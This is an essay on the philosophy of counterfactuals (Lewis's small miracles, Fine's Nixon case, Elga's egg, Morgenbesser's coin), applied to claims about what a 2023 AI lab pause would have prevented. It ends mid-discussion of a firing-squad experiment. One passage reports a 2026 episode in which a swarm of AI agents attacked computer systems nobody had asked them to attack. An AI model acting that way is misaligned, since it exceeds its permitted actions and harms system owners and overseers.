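# Backtracking counterfactuals and claims about what would have happened had AI labs paused

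## What it means to say that harm would have been averted had labs paused

A counterfactual is a conditional about what would have happened had something been otherwise. In arguments about artificial intelligence, people ask whether some harm would still have happened if the AI labs, the companies that build the most capable systems, had paused for a while. The answer depends partly on facts about AI and partly on how we imagine the pause, above all on whether we keep earlier events as they were or change them so that they lead up to a pause. Philosophers call a reading that changes earlier events a backtracking reading. The philosopher David Lewis argued in the 1970s that in ordinary cases we keep earlier events as they were.

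### The letter of March 2023

The best-known proposal for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. The signatories called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI had released earlier that month, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

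The signatories also wanted labs and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Developers would meanwhile help policymakers set up regulators, liability rules and a way of tracking large pools of computing power. Most other work on AI could continue. The institute later explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not asking for a halt to all AI research, or for anyone to stop using systems already on the market.

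The institute's page lists 31,810 signatures. *FLI open letter*, a forum post that reproduced the text, lists prominent signatories including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the politician Andrew Yang, and Connor Leahy and Emad Mostaque of the AI companies Conjecture and Stability. Bengio signed on 29 March, a week after the letter's printed date, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), published by his research institute, Mila. Labs could therefore have acted on the request from about April 2023 at the earliest.

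The labs did not act on the letter. Six months later, in September 2023, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* described work on advanced AI as "still charging ahead", and Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, wrote that companies and consumers had only sped up their adoption of the technology. The letter did produce a public argument. Axios credited it with making it more respectable to voice deep fears about AI, while the White House was collecting voluntary safety commitments from companies and the British government was preparing a summit on the most advanced models. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, thought the voluntary commitments were "not nearly up to the task".

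Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who helped to organise the pause letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop companies from working towards models more powerful than GPT-4, and that executives had carried on because they were locked in a "race to the bottom". Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician who signed the letter, said in Analytics India Magazine's *No, the Infamous 6-Month AI Pause Letter Wasn't a Failure* that an immediate six-month pause was both unrealistic and insufficient, and that the signatories had proposed it to give the discussion something concrete. If even its proponents thought a pause unlikely in the conditions of early 2023, then any claim about what it would have achieved has to include a stated or tacit assumption about what overcame those conditions.

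### Two verdicts in hindsight

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the idea of pausing or slowing AI in 2023 "made little sense back then" because nobody could have used the extra time well (Amodei, 2026). The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. In his view, slowing down to study their alignment (whether an AI system reliably does what its developers intend) would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

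Amodei's argument suggests that if labs had paused in 2023, they would have learned little about alignment in the time they gained, though he did not word it as a counterfactual or name any harm that a pause would or would not have prevented. The claim can be disputed on the facts, since some people argued in the debates of 2023 that models had finally become capable enough for useful experiments on how to understand them, change their behaviour and catch them deceiving. Amodei also runs one of the companies that would have had to pause, which does not refute his argument but is a reason to want to hear it from someone else as well.

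Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, came closer to stating an explicit conditional. Hendrycks told Analytics India Magazine that a company that paused would see its competitors go ahead, and that if the companies did decide to stop, the effect might not be very positive because "many others would just keep doing the same thing". Hendrycks concluded that some outside party has to be able to make all of them stop together.

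Amodei and Hendrycks were both sceptical that a pause in 2023 would have done any good, but they had different pauses in mind. Hendrycks doubted the value of a halt by some developers while others continued, whereas the institute had asked for one that covered every key actor. Amodei's objection applies even if everyone stops, since it concerns what the stopped labs could have learned. A defender of the letter could accept all of Hendrycks's point and much of Amodei's, and still hold that six months of universal restraint would have left behind audited safety protocols and the habit of coordinating. The claim that "a pause would have helped" does not specify which of these histories is meant.

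### Counterfactuals, possible worlds and determinism

In "Had the labs paused, the harm would not have happened", the "had" part is the antecedent and the "would have" part is the consequent. The speaker normally takes the antecedent to be false. Elementary logic handles counterfactuals poorly because it counts every "if" statement with a false antecedent as true. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the example of a piece of butter that nobody heated. "If it had been heated to 150°F, it would have melted" is true and "If it had been heated to 150°F, it would not have melted" is false, although both have the same false antecedent. The truth of the first sentence must therefore depend on more than what happened to the butter.

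Philosophers usually explain what more is needed in terms of possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way that the whole of history could have gone. Roughly, a counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in the closest worlds where its antecedent is true, meaning those otherwise most similar to the actual world. Butter melts at that temperature in the close worlds, and we ignore remote worlds where different chemistry keeps it from melting.

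The answer then depends on what counts as similar, and people can differ about that while agreeing on all the facts. A well-known pair of examples puts Julius Caesar in command during the Korean War. One speaker says Caesar would have used the atom bomb, and another says he would have used catapults. Both may know all there is to know about Caesar and Korea. The first speaker holds the weapons of the 1950s fixed and gives Caesar access to them, while the second holds fixed Caesar's own knowledge of weapons. Until they settle which to hold fixed, they have no real disagreement to resolve, and more historical research will not help them.

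Extra detail in the antecedent can also turn a verdict around. It may be true that had the labs paused, a certain harm would not have happened, and true as well that had the labs paused while a government laboratory carried on in secret, the harm would have happened. There is no contradiction here. The added clause directs attention to worlds further from ours, and things go differently there. (For this reason one cannot refute a pause claim merely by describing some pause that would have failed. One has to show that it is among the closest.)

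Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at any one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens at every other time. If it is true, each lab's decision to carry on in April 2023 followed from the laws and the state of the world in, say, 1923. A world in which the labs pause must therefore differ from ours either in its laws, if only through what Lewis called a small miracle, or in its past, at every earlier time.

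Determinism may well be false, but a milder form of the difficulty remains because the labs had ordinary reasons for what they did. Tegmark and Hendrycks both pointed to competition. To imagine a pause, we must suppose either that the labs stopped despite equally strong competition, or that competition had weakened beforehand, making it natural for them to stop.

### Claims about 2023 and forecasts of a future pause

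Claims about a future pause are easy to mistake for claims about the pause that did not happen. Two recent pieces, for example, disagree about whether to pause, a choice that is still open. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A day later, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). He argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown.

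A forecast of the form "if the labs pause next year, this harm will not happen" is about a pause that may still happen. If it does, everyone will be able to see which labs stopped, for how long, and what made them stop, and can then wait to see whether the harm occurs, so the forecaster need not specify these details in advance. The labs did not pause in 2023, so anyone who claims that a pause then would have averted a harm has to supply the details or leave the listener to guess them. A forecast can become a counterfactual if the pause never happens. Anyone who said in March 2023 that a pause would make the world safer was making a forecast, which nobody could score because the labs did not pause.

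The evidence differs too. In September 2026, Amodei held that slowing down in 2023 would have been pointless, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk because researchers can learn much more from current models about how AI goes wrong. These opinions are consistent, so a good case for pausing in 2027 does not by itself show that pausing in 2023 would have prevented any harm.

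### The running claim and the antecedent problem

One claim will serve as the example throughout:

> Had the leading labs paused for six months from April 2023, harm H would not have happened.

H is a hypothetical serious harm caused by AI systems in 2026. A real incident would make a poor example because readers would bring their own views about who was at fault and how bad it was. The obvious candidate is the 2026 episode in which, as Amodei recounts, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. That episode did little economic damage and hurt no one, so it is hardly serious enough. It is also best to count a near-copy of H that happens some months later as H. Otherwise a pause that merely delayed everything by half a year would make the claim true, which is not what people mean when they say that a pause would have prevented something.

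The claim has no settled truth value, even though it gives a start date, a duration and a set of actors, because it does not specify what we are to suppose when we suppose the pause. This antecedent problem has two parts.

Pauses can differ in who stops, what they stop, for how long, and what continues meanwhile. "The leading labs" is narrower than the letter's "all AI labs", and a lab that halts its largest training run may or may not go on gathering data and improving its methods for the next one. People who argued about pausing in 2023 meant quite different things by it. *Pause For Thought*, an account of one such debate, covers proposals ranging from asking companies to stop for six months to a ban that states would enforce by monitoring high-performance chips.

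The route to the pause consists of the earlier events that bring it about in the imagined history. The letter allowed for two routes, a voluntary agreement among the labs and a moratorium imposed by governments. Others are possible, such as a frightening accident in 2022 or a licensing law passed years before. The same version of the pause can come about by different routes. The same labs could stop the same training runs for the same six months because their chief executives agreed to in late March, or because a regulator with long-standing powers ordered them to, and the circumstances in which they resumed work on 1 October would be rather different in the two cases.

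That difference can change whether H is averted. If the imagined history matches the actual one until just before April 2023, the labs resume in October under the same competitive pressure and weak rules, and H may well happen anyway. If the labs instead pause because strong government control of AI began some years earlier, that control may still be in force in 2026 and prevent H.

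## Lewis's similarity semantics and the small miracle

Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, tried to explain why people ordinarily hold the past fixed when they imagine a different present. If he had been typing different words one day, different words would have been on the page the next, but it is hard to say anything clearly true about how the day before would have differed. Lewis called this pattern, in which later events depend on earlier ones and not the reverse, the asymmetry of counterfactual dependence. He granted that we sometimes reason backwards, as when we say that Jim, who is proud, would ask Jack for help only if they had not quarrelled the day before. But he took the non-backtracking reading to be standard.

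### Two analyses of counterfactuals

Lewis labelled his general truth condition Analysis 2. In slightly simplified wording, it is this:

> "If A had been the case, C would have been the case" is true if and only if some possible world where A and C both hold is more similar overall to the actual world than any world where A holds and C fails.

If A holds in no possible world, the conditional is trivially true. Lewis compared worlds in this way, rather than referring to "the closest worlds", because sometimes there are none. For example, the antecedent "had the pause lasted longer than six months" has no closest worlds if shorter pauses are closer to what happened, because for any pause that exceeds six months there is a closer one that exceeds it by half as much. On this analysis, the running claim is true if some world where the leading labs pause and H does not happen is closer to ours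 than every world where they pause and H happens.

None of this explains what makes one world more similar to ours than another. Lewis considered this vagueness a virtue because different conversations call for different standards of similarity, as with Caesar in Korea. But Analysis 2 settles few particular cases until somebody specifies which similarities matter and how much.

Lewis also described a simpler Analysis 1, for antecedents about a particular stretch of time. Here we consider every world that meets four conditions:

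1. The antecedent is true there.
2. The world is exactly like ours until a transition period that begins shortly before the time of the antecedent.
3. After the time of the antecedent, the world obeys our laws of nature.
4. In between, it departs from ours no more than the antecedent requires.

The counterfactual is true if the consequent holds in all of these worlds. The transition period avoids absurd jumps. If a match lies a foot from the matchbox until the instant we suppose someone strikes it, the match must cross that foot in no time. Likewise, someone at a lab must decide to pause and tell the staff before its machines stop.

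Lewis called Analysis 1 "an instructive error, not a dead loss", but he wanted something better for two reasons. It does not apply to the many antecedents that concern no particular time, such as "if kangaroos had no tails". It also makes the past independent of the present by definition. Lewis did not want to rule out in this way cases where the past might depend on the present, such as time travel, which readers can follow in stories, or particles that outrun light, which physicists have taken seriously. He wanted the fixed past to follow from a ranking of worlds that did not mention the direction of time, together with contingent facts about our world.

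Neither reason matters much for a pause in 2023, because it has a specific date and involves no time travel. Someone who only wants a verdict can therefore use Analysis 1. The ranking is still useful because it shows how little weight to give to similarities between the imagined 2026 and the real one.

### Nixon and the button

In 1975 the philosopher Kit Fine raised a hard case for Lewis's theory. It seems true that if President Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. Suppose that no holocaust ever happens in the actual world. Then a world where Nixon presses the button and a small fault stops the signal is much more like ours than a world devastated by nuclear war. If similarity decides what would have happened, there would have been no holocaust if Nixon had pressed the button.

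The same reasoning would imply that every claim that a pause would have averted H is false. In the example H happened, so a world where the labs pause and H happens anyway looks more like ours than one where they pause and H doesn't happen.

Lewis replied that the similarity we judge offhand is not the similarity that governs counterfactuals. He proposed to start from counterfactuals we are sure are true and work back to the standards of similarity that would make them true. He assumed that the laws are deterministic, that Nixon does not press the button at time t, and that the launch system is automatic and in perfect order. On these assumptions, Fine's counterfactual is plainly true. Lewis then compared four kinds of world in which Nixon presses the button.

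In the first world, events match actual history exactly until shortly before t. Then a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, contrary to our laws. Nixon presses the button, and the holocaust follows with no further violation of those laws. (The firing is a miracle only relative to our laws. On Lewis's view, laws have no exceptions, so no world can violate its own.) People have this sort of world in mind when they accept the counterfactual, so the right ranking must put it ahead of the others.

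In another candidate world, there is no miracle, and Nixon presses the button in accordance with our laws. Given determinism, that world's past must differ from ours at every moment, and nothing guarantees that the differences shrink as we go back. Lewis concluded that a world with a small miracle and a long stretch of history exactly like ours is more similar to our world than this one is. He also took up the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's point that counterfactuals would be useless to us if we had to work out what such a different past would contain, because we know far too little.

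Fine's own rival world has two small miracles. The first makes extra neurons fire, so Nixon presses the button, and the second stops the signal in the wire. There is no holocaust, but the world no longer matches ours exactly. Nixon's fingerprints are on the button, his gin bottle is emptier, a tape has recorded the click, and light carrying the image of his finger is travelling into space. Perhaps his memoirs are also more sanctimonious and change a few readers' lives. For the holocaust world to count as closer to ours than this one, approximate resemblance cannot outweigh even one additional small miracle.

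A thorough enough cover-up could make the world permanently match ours again. The sweat would have to return to Nixon's fingertip, the magnetised grains on the tape would have to rearrange themselves, the wire would have to cool without warming anything around it, and his memories would have to change. Each of these changes needs a different kind of violation of the laws of nature in a different place, and together they make up a very big miracle. Even a perfect match throughout the future does not justify a miracle that big.

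From these comparisons Lewis drew up a list of priorities, the most important first:

1. Avoid big, widespread and varied violations of law.
2. Make the region of space and time that matches ours perfectly as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local and simple violations of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate match, even in matters that concern us greatly.

The cover-up world does badly on the first of these, the world without miracles on the second, and the world where the signal dies on the third. The holocaust world does badly only on the fourth.

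Pruss (2003), in *David Lewis's Counterfactual Arrow of Time*, remarks that Lewis rigged the list to get the right answer to Fine. Lewis did, and was open about it. The test is whether the list also explains the asymmetry of counterfactual dependence. Pruss concedes that such an explanation would be impressive, since none of the four priorities distinguishes past from future. The list is still a common starting point. *Counterfactual quantum measurements* (2026) starts from it to extend counterfactual reasoning to quantum theory, and identifies the list's reliance on deterministic laws as one of the main hurdles.

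If the laws leave room for chance, a signal can fail in the wire by chance without violating any law, and all the traces of Nixon's deed can vanish the same way. In a 1986 postscript, Lewis called a remarkable conspiracy of chance events a "quasi-miracle" and held that it makes a world as distant as a big miracle does. *Counterfactuals, causal independence and conceptual circularity* (Schaffer 2004) describes an awkward result of this, taken from the philosopher John Hawthorne. Lightning kills a man who was about to flip a coin a million times. Had he lived, he might have flipped all tails, since there was some chance of it. But Lewis's amended list implies that he would not have, because a million tails in a row is a quasi-miracle.

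### Why it takes more to rejoin our history than to leave it

In the Nixon case, a small miracle was enough to depart from actual history, but rejoining it exactly took a huge one. Lewis called this the asymmetry of miracles and used it to explain why the past stays fixed. A miracle in a few neurons is enough to keep a perfectly matching past, whereas a perfectly matching future would require far too large a miracle.

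Lewis attributed the difference in the size of the miracles to what he called overdetermination. A determinant of a fact is a minimal set of conditions at one time that, given the laws, guarantees the fact. An event seldom has many determinants before it happens, though two bullets piercing a heart at the same moment are a standard exception. Lewis thought it has a great many afterwards, because whatever happens leaves widespread traces, and many separate combinations of them would each guarantee that it happened. A small miracle can therefore make a world diverge from actual history by breaking the links from a few earlier conditions, whereas reconvergence would require breaking the links to all of the later traces. Lewis considered this asymmetry contingent, since in a universe consisting of one atom, divergence and reconvergence would take miracles of the same size.

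Tomkow and Vihvelin point out in *The Temporal Asymmetry of Counterfactuals* that ordinary traces are weaker than this argument needs. Clues in a detective story are evidence of a crime but can mislead, whereas Lewis's determinants guarantee it. They also argue that such guarantees would undermine Analysis 1. In the actual world, certain earlier conditions kept Nixon's extra neurons from firing. Suppose those conditions left traces that guarantee them. One tiny miracle cannot have removed all the traces, so most still exist when Nixon presses the button in the imagined world. These traces guarantee the conditions, which in turn guarantee that he does not press it. The state of the world at that moment therefore violates the laws of nature, and nothing can follow from it lawfully.

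### Elga's egg

In *Statistical mechanics and the asymmetry of counterfactual dependence*, Elga argued that for many everyday events there is no asymmetry of miracles. At 8:00 Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan, and at 8:05 there is a cooked egg in it. We want to say that if she had not cracked the egg, there would have been no cooked egg at 8:05. By Lewis's similarity criteria, the closest world should be one where a few neurons fire shortly before 8:00 and she puts the egg back in the refrigerator. Elga constructed a rival world that also contains only one small miracle but matches our world perfectly after 8:05 instead of before 8:00.

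If the velocity of every particle in the world were reversed at exactly 8:05, Newton's laws, which Elga assumes for simplicity, would make events run like a film played backwards. The egg would give up its heat to the pan, vibrations in the pan and the air would converge on it, and it would turn raw and leap into its shell, which would close around it.

This takes extremely precise coordination. The molecules of a cooked egg in a pan can be arranged in countless ways that look the same to us, and only a tiny proportion of these lead to the egg uncooking itself. Those arrangements are scattered through the space of possible states in minute specks and thin threads, so almost any small change to one of them gives an arrangement that doesn't uncook the egg. If a few molecules of the pan are shifted slightly, they strike their neighbours at the wrong angles, the disturbance spreads, and the converging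 waves never form, so the egg stays in the pan and cools.

If we reverse all the velocities again, we get a state that differs from the real state at 8:05 only in the position of a few molecules, but its lawful past does not include Gretta cracking an egg. Joining that past to our actual future at 8:05 requires only a small miracle.

In Elga's world, a rotten slime formed in the pan long ago and has been growing fresher ever since. Shortly before 8:00, the kitchen walls and furniture gave off light that left through the window carrying an image of Gretta cracking an egg. She remembers cracking it, though she never did. Lewis thought the miracle must be big because he assumed that a world without the event would contain no traces of it until a miracle made them all at once. In Elga's world, the traces are already in place by 8:05, formed through lawful but extremely improbable processes.

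Both worlds now contain one small miracle and a vast region of perfect match, and Lewis's priorities give no reason to prefer the one where Gretta puts the egg back. Elga's objection depends on our being sure that if she had put it back, she would not have had a cooked egg. It refutes Lewis's explanation of why the past stays fixed, but does not challenge our everyday judgments about what would have happened.

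Lewis acknowledged the case but, as far as Schaffer knows, never decided on a remedy. Dohrn (2020), in *Should Special Science Laws Be Written into the Semantics of Counterfactuals?*, reports that Lewis did suggest counting "counter-entropic funnybusiness" as a dissimilarity, but finds that one way of spelling this out fails. Other philosophers look to physics for a new explanation. Loewer appeals to contingent facts and to laws such as the second law of thermodynamics, by which the entropy of an isolated system (roughly, its disorder) almost never decreases. Loew (2017), in *The Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, describes David Albert's account as the most influential. On this account, we hold fixed a further law about the past, the "past hypothesis", which is usually understood to mean that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. That would exclude eggs that form out of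 slime.

Pruss accepts Elga's case but considers it special because its antecedent is about something not happening. The same is true of a pause, since pausing means not training. Pruss attributes the asymmetry to the antecedents we choose. In everyday life we ask about events that a small change shortly beforehand could have brought about, so the past hardly has to change. If that is right, we should expect trouble with antecedents that no small, late change could bring about, and a pause by many labs at once may be one of them.

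### Which later facts stay fixed

Anyone who imagines a pause in 2023 must also decide what to assume about the following years. Lewis's fourth priority, which concerns approximate match, is unclear on this because he was not sure whether such match should have little weight or none. He wrote that different cases come out differently and that he would like to know why.

One troubling case comes from the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. Lucky bets tails on a coin toss whose outcome is pure chance, and he loses when the coin lands heads. It seems true that if he had bet heads, he would have won, but Lewis's list does not guarantee this. Among worlds where Lucky bets heads, those where the coin lands heads resemble ours in how it lands, while those where it lands tails resemble ours in that he loses. Schaffer observes that either fact might have the wider consequences, so we cannot settle the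 matter by adding up resemblances.

Schaffer proposes counting match only in facts that are causally independent of the antecedent. How the coin lands does not depend on Lucky's bet, so we hold it fixed, but we let whether he wins vary because that does depend on the bet. The proposal also handles Gretta's egg. Elga's world matches ours after 8:05, but that match does not count because what happens after 8:05 depends on whether she cracks the egg. *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* shows that a structural causal model, a set of equations stating how each variable depends on its causes, also makes Lucky win if we change the bet and leave the coin alone.

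In *Counterfactuals and Explanation*, Kment (2006) proposes a more general principle: a fact that holds in two worlds makes them closer if and only if it has the same explanation in both. Kment supports this with two examples about a man named Bugsy, who has two random coin-tossing machines, uses one and gets heads. Most people do not accept that the coin would still have landed heads if he had used the other machine. But if he had offered you a bet on heads and you had declined, they would accept that you would have won if you had taken it. Using the other machine would have changed the result's causal history, but taking the bet would not.

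Kment also gives a detailed example of a small miracle. Fred files his tax return late and pays a penalty. In the closest worlds where he files it two hours before the deadline, history matches ours until shortly before, when something tiny changes, and he files the return and gets no penalty. A second tiny miracle, in the tax office's computer, could give Fred a penalty anyway, as in reality. But that penalty would have a different explanation from the real one, so the resemblance does not make that world closer to ours, while the additional miracle makes it less close. If the tax office sometimes penalises punctual people by chance, Fred might or might not have escaped the penalty.

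Lewis could not accept these proposals without circularity, because they use causation to explain counterfactuals and he hoped to define causation in terms of counterfactuals. This is not a problem for people who argue about pauses, since they rely on causal knowledge anyway.

Some philosophers think the common verdict on the coin is wrong. In *Morgenbesser's Coin*, Loewenstein imagines returning to the moment before Lucky's bet, changing the bet, and letting events unfold again. If the toss is really a matter of chance, it could go either way the second time. Loewenstein suggests that our intuitions about pure chance are unreliable because we are used to events whose causes make them nearly certain.

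Goodsell (2021), in *Tossing Morgenbesser's Coin*, derives a paradox from the common verdict. In the example, infinitely many isolated coins all land heads by coincidence. For any one coin, it seems that if the others had landed in a normal pattern, with infinitely many heads and infinitely many tails, that coin would still have landed heads. But the others land in a normal pattern exactly when all the coins do, because adding one coin cannot make a finite number of heads or tails infinite. So if all the coins had landed in a normal pattern, that coin would have landed heads. The same is true of every coin, yet they cannot all land heads in a normal pattern. Goodsell therefore holds that we cannot say how Morgenbesser's coin would have landed. The argument assumes that equivalent antecedents have the same consequences, which most but not all philosophers accept.

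The dispute bears on how far we can use hindsight. Phillips, in *Morgenbesser cases*, describes a man who just misses a plane, which then crashes because of unexpected chance events. He is relieved and thinks he would probably be dead if he had caught it. Someone who judges a pause using what happened in 2024 and 2025 reasons in the same way. If Loewenstein or Goodsell is right, we cannot assume that chance events of those years would have turned out as they did. We can still assume that their probabilities would have been the same where the pause would not have affected them, which is nearly as good for most purposes.

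#### Chips and other states' policies

Suppose a chip sold in 2025 came from a design finished by early 2023 and a factory already under construction, and had plenty of buyers other than the labs that pause. The pause removes none of these causes, so we may keep the chip in the imagined history. Now suppose the manufacturer expanded because the leading labs placed enormous orders for training runs that, in the imagined history, they put off. The pause then removes part of the explanation for the chips, so a sceptic who argues that the labs would soon have made up the lost time may not take the chips of 2025 for granted. The sceptic may still argue that other customers would have paid for them, or that the orders would have come six months later, but has to give reasons.

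Another state's policy can be harder to judge. A government may have had long-standing domestic reasons for its 2024 AI policy, yet the policy may have passed only because nothing had made legislators reconsider it, as a pause abroad might have done. Kment discusses the same difficulty with an unreliable version of Nixon's button. If the signal dies by chance, ordinary life in London goes on, with the same causes as in the actual world. We still can't assume that London would have been fine, because its ordinary life also depends on the absence of a war. Similarly, if a pause might have stopped the policy, we can't hold the policy fixed merely because its drafters had the same motives.

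However, a fact's history need not stay the same in every detail. Kment imagines a lottery that somebody helped set up ten years ago by making a call on one of two identical phones. If she had used the other phone, the causal history of today's draw would be slightly different, but most people think the same ticket would have won. Kment takes this to show that the principle is only approximately right. For chips, losing one purchase order among thousands should make no difference, while losing the main customers should, but Kment gives no exact rule for the cases in between.

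### One executive and one small miracle

The simplest pause to imagine is one by a single lab. Suppose that in late March 2023 its chief executive read the open letter and decided to keep training. On the non-backtracking reading, the imagined history contains the same letter, the same rivals and investors, and the same weak rules. Then, a few days before April, some neurons fire in the executive's brain that did not actually fire, and the executive decides to stop training for six months. That firing is the only miracle. The staff, the board and the rival labs respond as people with their actual beliefs and motives would.

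The miracle lets us consider the decision to pause without also supposing that competition was weaker or the executive more cautious all along. We don't have to believe that a pause could really have come about through such a miracle.

What follows the small miracle has to come from ordinary causes. A defender of the pause cannot add that rival executives suddenly changed their minds too, since each change would need its own miracle. If several labs pause, one earlier change might therefore be a smaller departure from actual history. A sceptic cannot argue that things would have been back to normal by 2026 because such a history is more like ours. This is Fine's objection again, and the answer is again that approximate resemblance in 2026 counts for little or nothing. If the lab catches up, something in the imagined history must cause it to, such as investors who demand it. Hendrycks's point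 that competitors would go ahead is the right kind of argument, because it concerns what other companies would have done.

Whether H happens then depends on how H came about in the actual world. If it resulted from a flaw in this lab's own system, and the lab's researchers would have used the extra six months to develop a test that catches such flaws and kept using it, then H does not happen in the closest worlds, and the pause would have averted it. But if H came from the system of a rival that trained on its own schedule and ignored the pause, H happens just as it did. H also happens if the flaw was in this lab's system but the researchers would have learned nothing useful from the models of 2023, as Amodei believes. The lab then builds the same flawed system half a year late, and a near-copy of H follows, which counts as H.

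The imagined history is the same in all three cases until the executive decides to stop. Lewis's ranking does not help us choose between the cases. To do that, we need to know what caused H, what the researchers could have learned in six months, and how the rivals would have behaved.

Those facts may not yield a definite answer either. If H depended partly on chance, for example on whether an engineer happened to notice a warning in time, then it happens in some of the closest worlds and not in others. In that case, it is false both that H would not have happened had the lab paused and that it would have happened anyway. At most, one could truly say how much more or less likely a pause would have made H.

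## Backtracking readings and when people adopt them

People who wonder about a pause tend to ask what could have made the labs stop, and they answer with a frightening accident, a new law or a truce between rivals. They seldom begin with a few extra neurons firing in a chief executive's brain, though that is enough to start an imagined history. An accident, law or truce changes the months or years before April 2023, and may change what happens afterwards too. Lewis knew that people sometimes reason in this way, and offered an explanation of when they do. Psychologists have since run experiments that test part of it.

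### Jim, Jack and the quarrel

Lewis took his example from the philosopher P. B. Downing. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still very angry, so it seems that if Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would not help him. But Jim is proud and would never ask for help after a quarrel like that. So if he asked today, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would be his usual generous self and help him.

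Both arguments start from the same facts and supposition, but they reach opposite conclusions because the supposition conflicts with the facts. Jim quarrelled with Jack and does not ask for help after quarrels, yet we are to suppose that he asks, so we have to give up one of these facts. We can keep the quarrel and let Jim overcome his pride for once, in which case Jack refuses, or keep the pride and remove the quarrel, in which case Jack helps.

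The same choice arises when someone imagines that the labs had paused in 2023. Competition between the labs corresponds to the quarrel, and their unwillingness to stop while they compete to Jim's pride.

Lewis thought that readers would rightly accept the conclusion that Jack would help, but that they would soon drop it. He asked whether Jim loses anything through his pride. In this case Jim seems to lose nothing, since Jack would refuse if asked. Anyone who answers like that is again assuming that the quarrel happened, probably without noticing.

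### Why the reading shifts

Lewis explained the shift in four steps, beginning with the vagueness of counterfactuals. For example, it can be right to say that Caesar would have used the atom bomb if he had commanded in Korea, or that he would have used catapults, depending on the context, but it is not right to say both together.

Lewis held that we ordinarily resolve the vagueness of counterfactuals by keeping the past as it was, and he called this the standard resolution. On this reading, backtracking arguments are mistaken. If the present had been different, the same past causes would somehow have failed to have their usual effects, so Jim would have overcome his pride.

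Some contexts, however, favour a reading on which the past depends on the present. A speaker can create such a context by offering a backtracking argument, because cooperative listeners adopt whichever reading gives the speaker a chance of being right. People return to the standard reading once they no longer need the special one, as they do when someone asks what Jim loses by being proud.

A sentence like "If Jim asked Jack for help today, there would have been no quarrel yesterday" can be true on the backtracking reading and false on the standard one. Out of context, it is neither clearly true nor clearly false. We tend to use the standard reading, but we also tend to interpret what someone has just said in a way that makes it true.

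Lewis treated the two readings as two ways of making one vague sentence precise. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) quotes the philosopher James Woodward, who regards them as two kinds of counterfactual with different truth conditions. The difference hardly matters for pause claims, because on either view a speaker who has not made clear which reading they mean has not yet made a definite claim.

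Listeners' willingness to accept a backtracking reading can cause confusion in a debate. Suppose one speaker argues that the labs would have paused only if something had scared them, and the audience accepts this. An opponent replies that investors would have driven the labs back to work in October. Both may be right, because the opponent is imagining labs that nothing had scared. They appear to disagree about what a pause would have done, but they are assuming different events leading up to it.

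### "They would have to have been frightened first"

Lewis noticed that backtracking often shows in the grammar. Speakers who backtrack readily replace "would have been" with a longer construction such as "would have to have been". He admitted using the longer form in his story of Jim and Jack to lure readers into the right context.

Grosu, Le and Ganea (2025), in *Backwards counterfactuals and the closest possible world*, give the example "If the dog had barked, he would have seen the mailman". The more natural reading is that the dog barks only when he has seen the mailman, though the sentence could also mean that barking would somehow have led him to see the mailman. "He would have to have seen the mailman" makes the first reading explicit. But "have to" doesn't always signal a reading of this kind, because people also use it about consequences. "Had the labs paused, they would have had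 to renegotiate their contracts for computing power" is about what happens after the pause begins. We have to check whether what "would have to" be so comes before the antecedent or after it.

Compare two wordings of the running claim:

> Had the leading labs paused for six months from April 2023, harm H would not have happened.

> If the leading labs had paused for six months from April 2023, they would have to have been frightened first, and harm H would not have happened.

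The shorter wording gives a listener no reason to change anything before late March 2023. The listener can take the labs as they were, imagine their training runs stopping, and ask what difference six months would have made. With the longer wording, the listener must also imagine something that frightened the labs. For example, one of their own systems might have done serious damage in 2022. Legislators, insurers, the labs' investors and others would have heard about that too, and might still have been worried after 1 October. Whether H happens then depends on the effects of both the accident and the pause.

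A speaker might add the words about fear only to make the pause sound more realistic. But those words change which evidence is relevant, because we now also need to know how governments and companies respond to accidents.

People can also easily use both readings in a single argument, which Lewis ruled out in the case of Caesar. Someone might say that frightened labs would have spent the six months working hard on safety, and also that the pause would have had few downsides because everything else would have stayed the same. The second claim assumes a history without whatever frightened the labs in the first.

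### A firing squad and two theories

Several psychologists have tested whether people hold the past fixed or change it when they imagine that something had happened differently. Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado (2013), in *Back on track*, use the example of a firing squad. Anne, the commander, blows a whistle, Bob and Chuck both shoot, and Dan dies. Bob and Chuck always shoot when Anne blows the whistle, they never miss, and one shot is enough to kill. The question is whether Dan would have survived if Bob had not shot.

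The computer scientist Judea Pearl says we should imagine an intervention that sets Bob's action from outside, cutting its link to Anne's signal and leaving everything else alone. Anne still gives the signal, Chuck still shoots, and Dan dies. Psychologists call this the pruning theory because it removes the link between an event and its usual causes. It doesn't use Lewis's ranking of worlds, but it keeps the past fixed, as his standard reading does.

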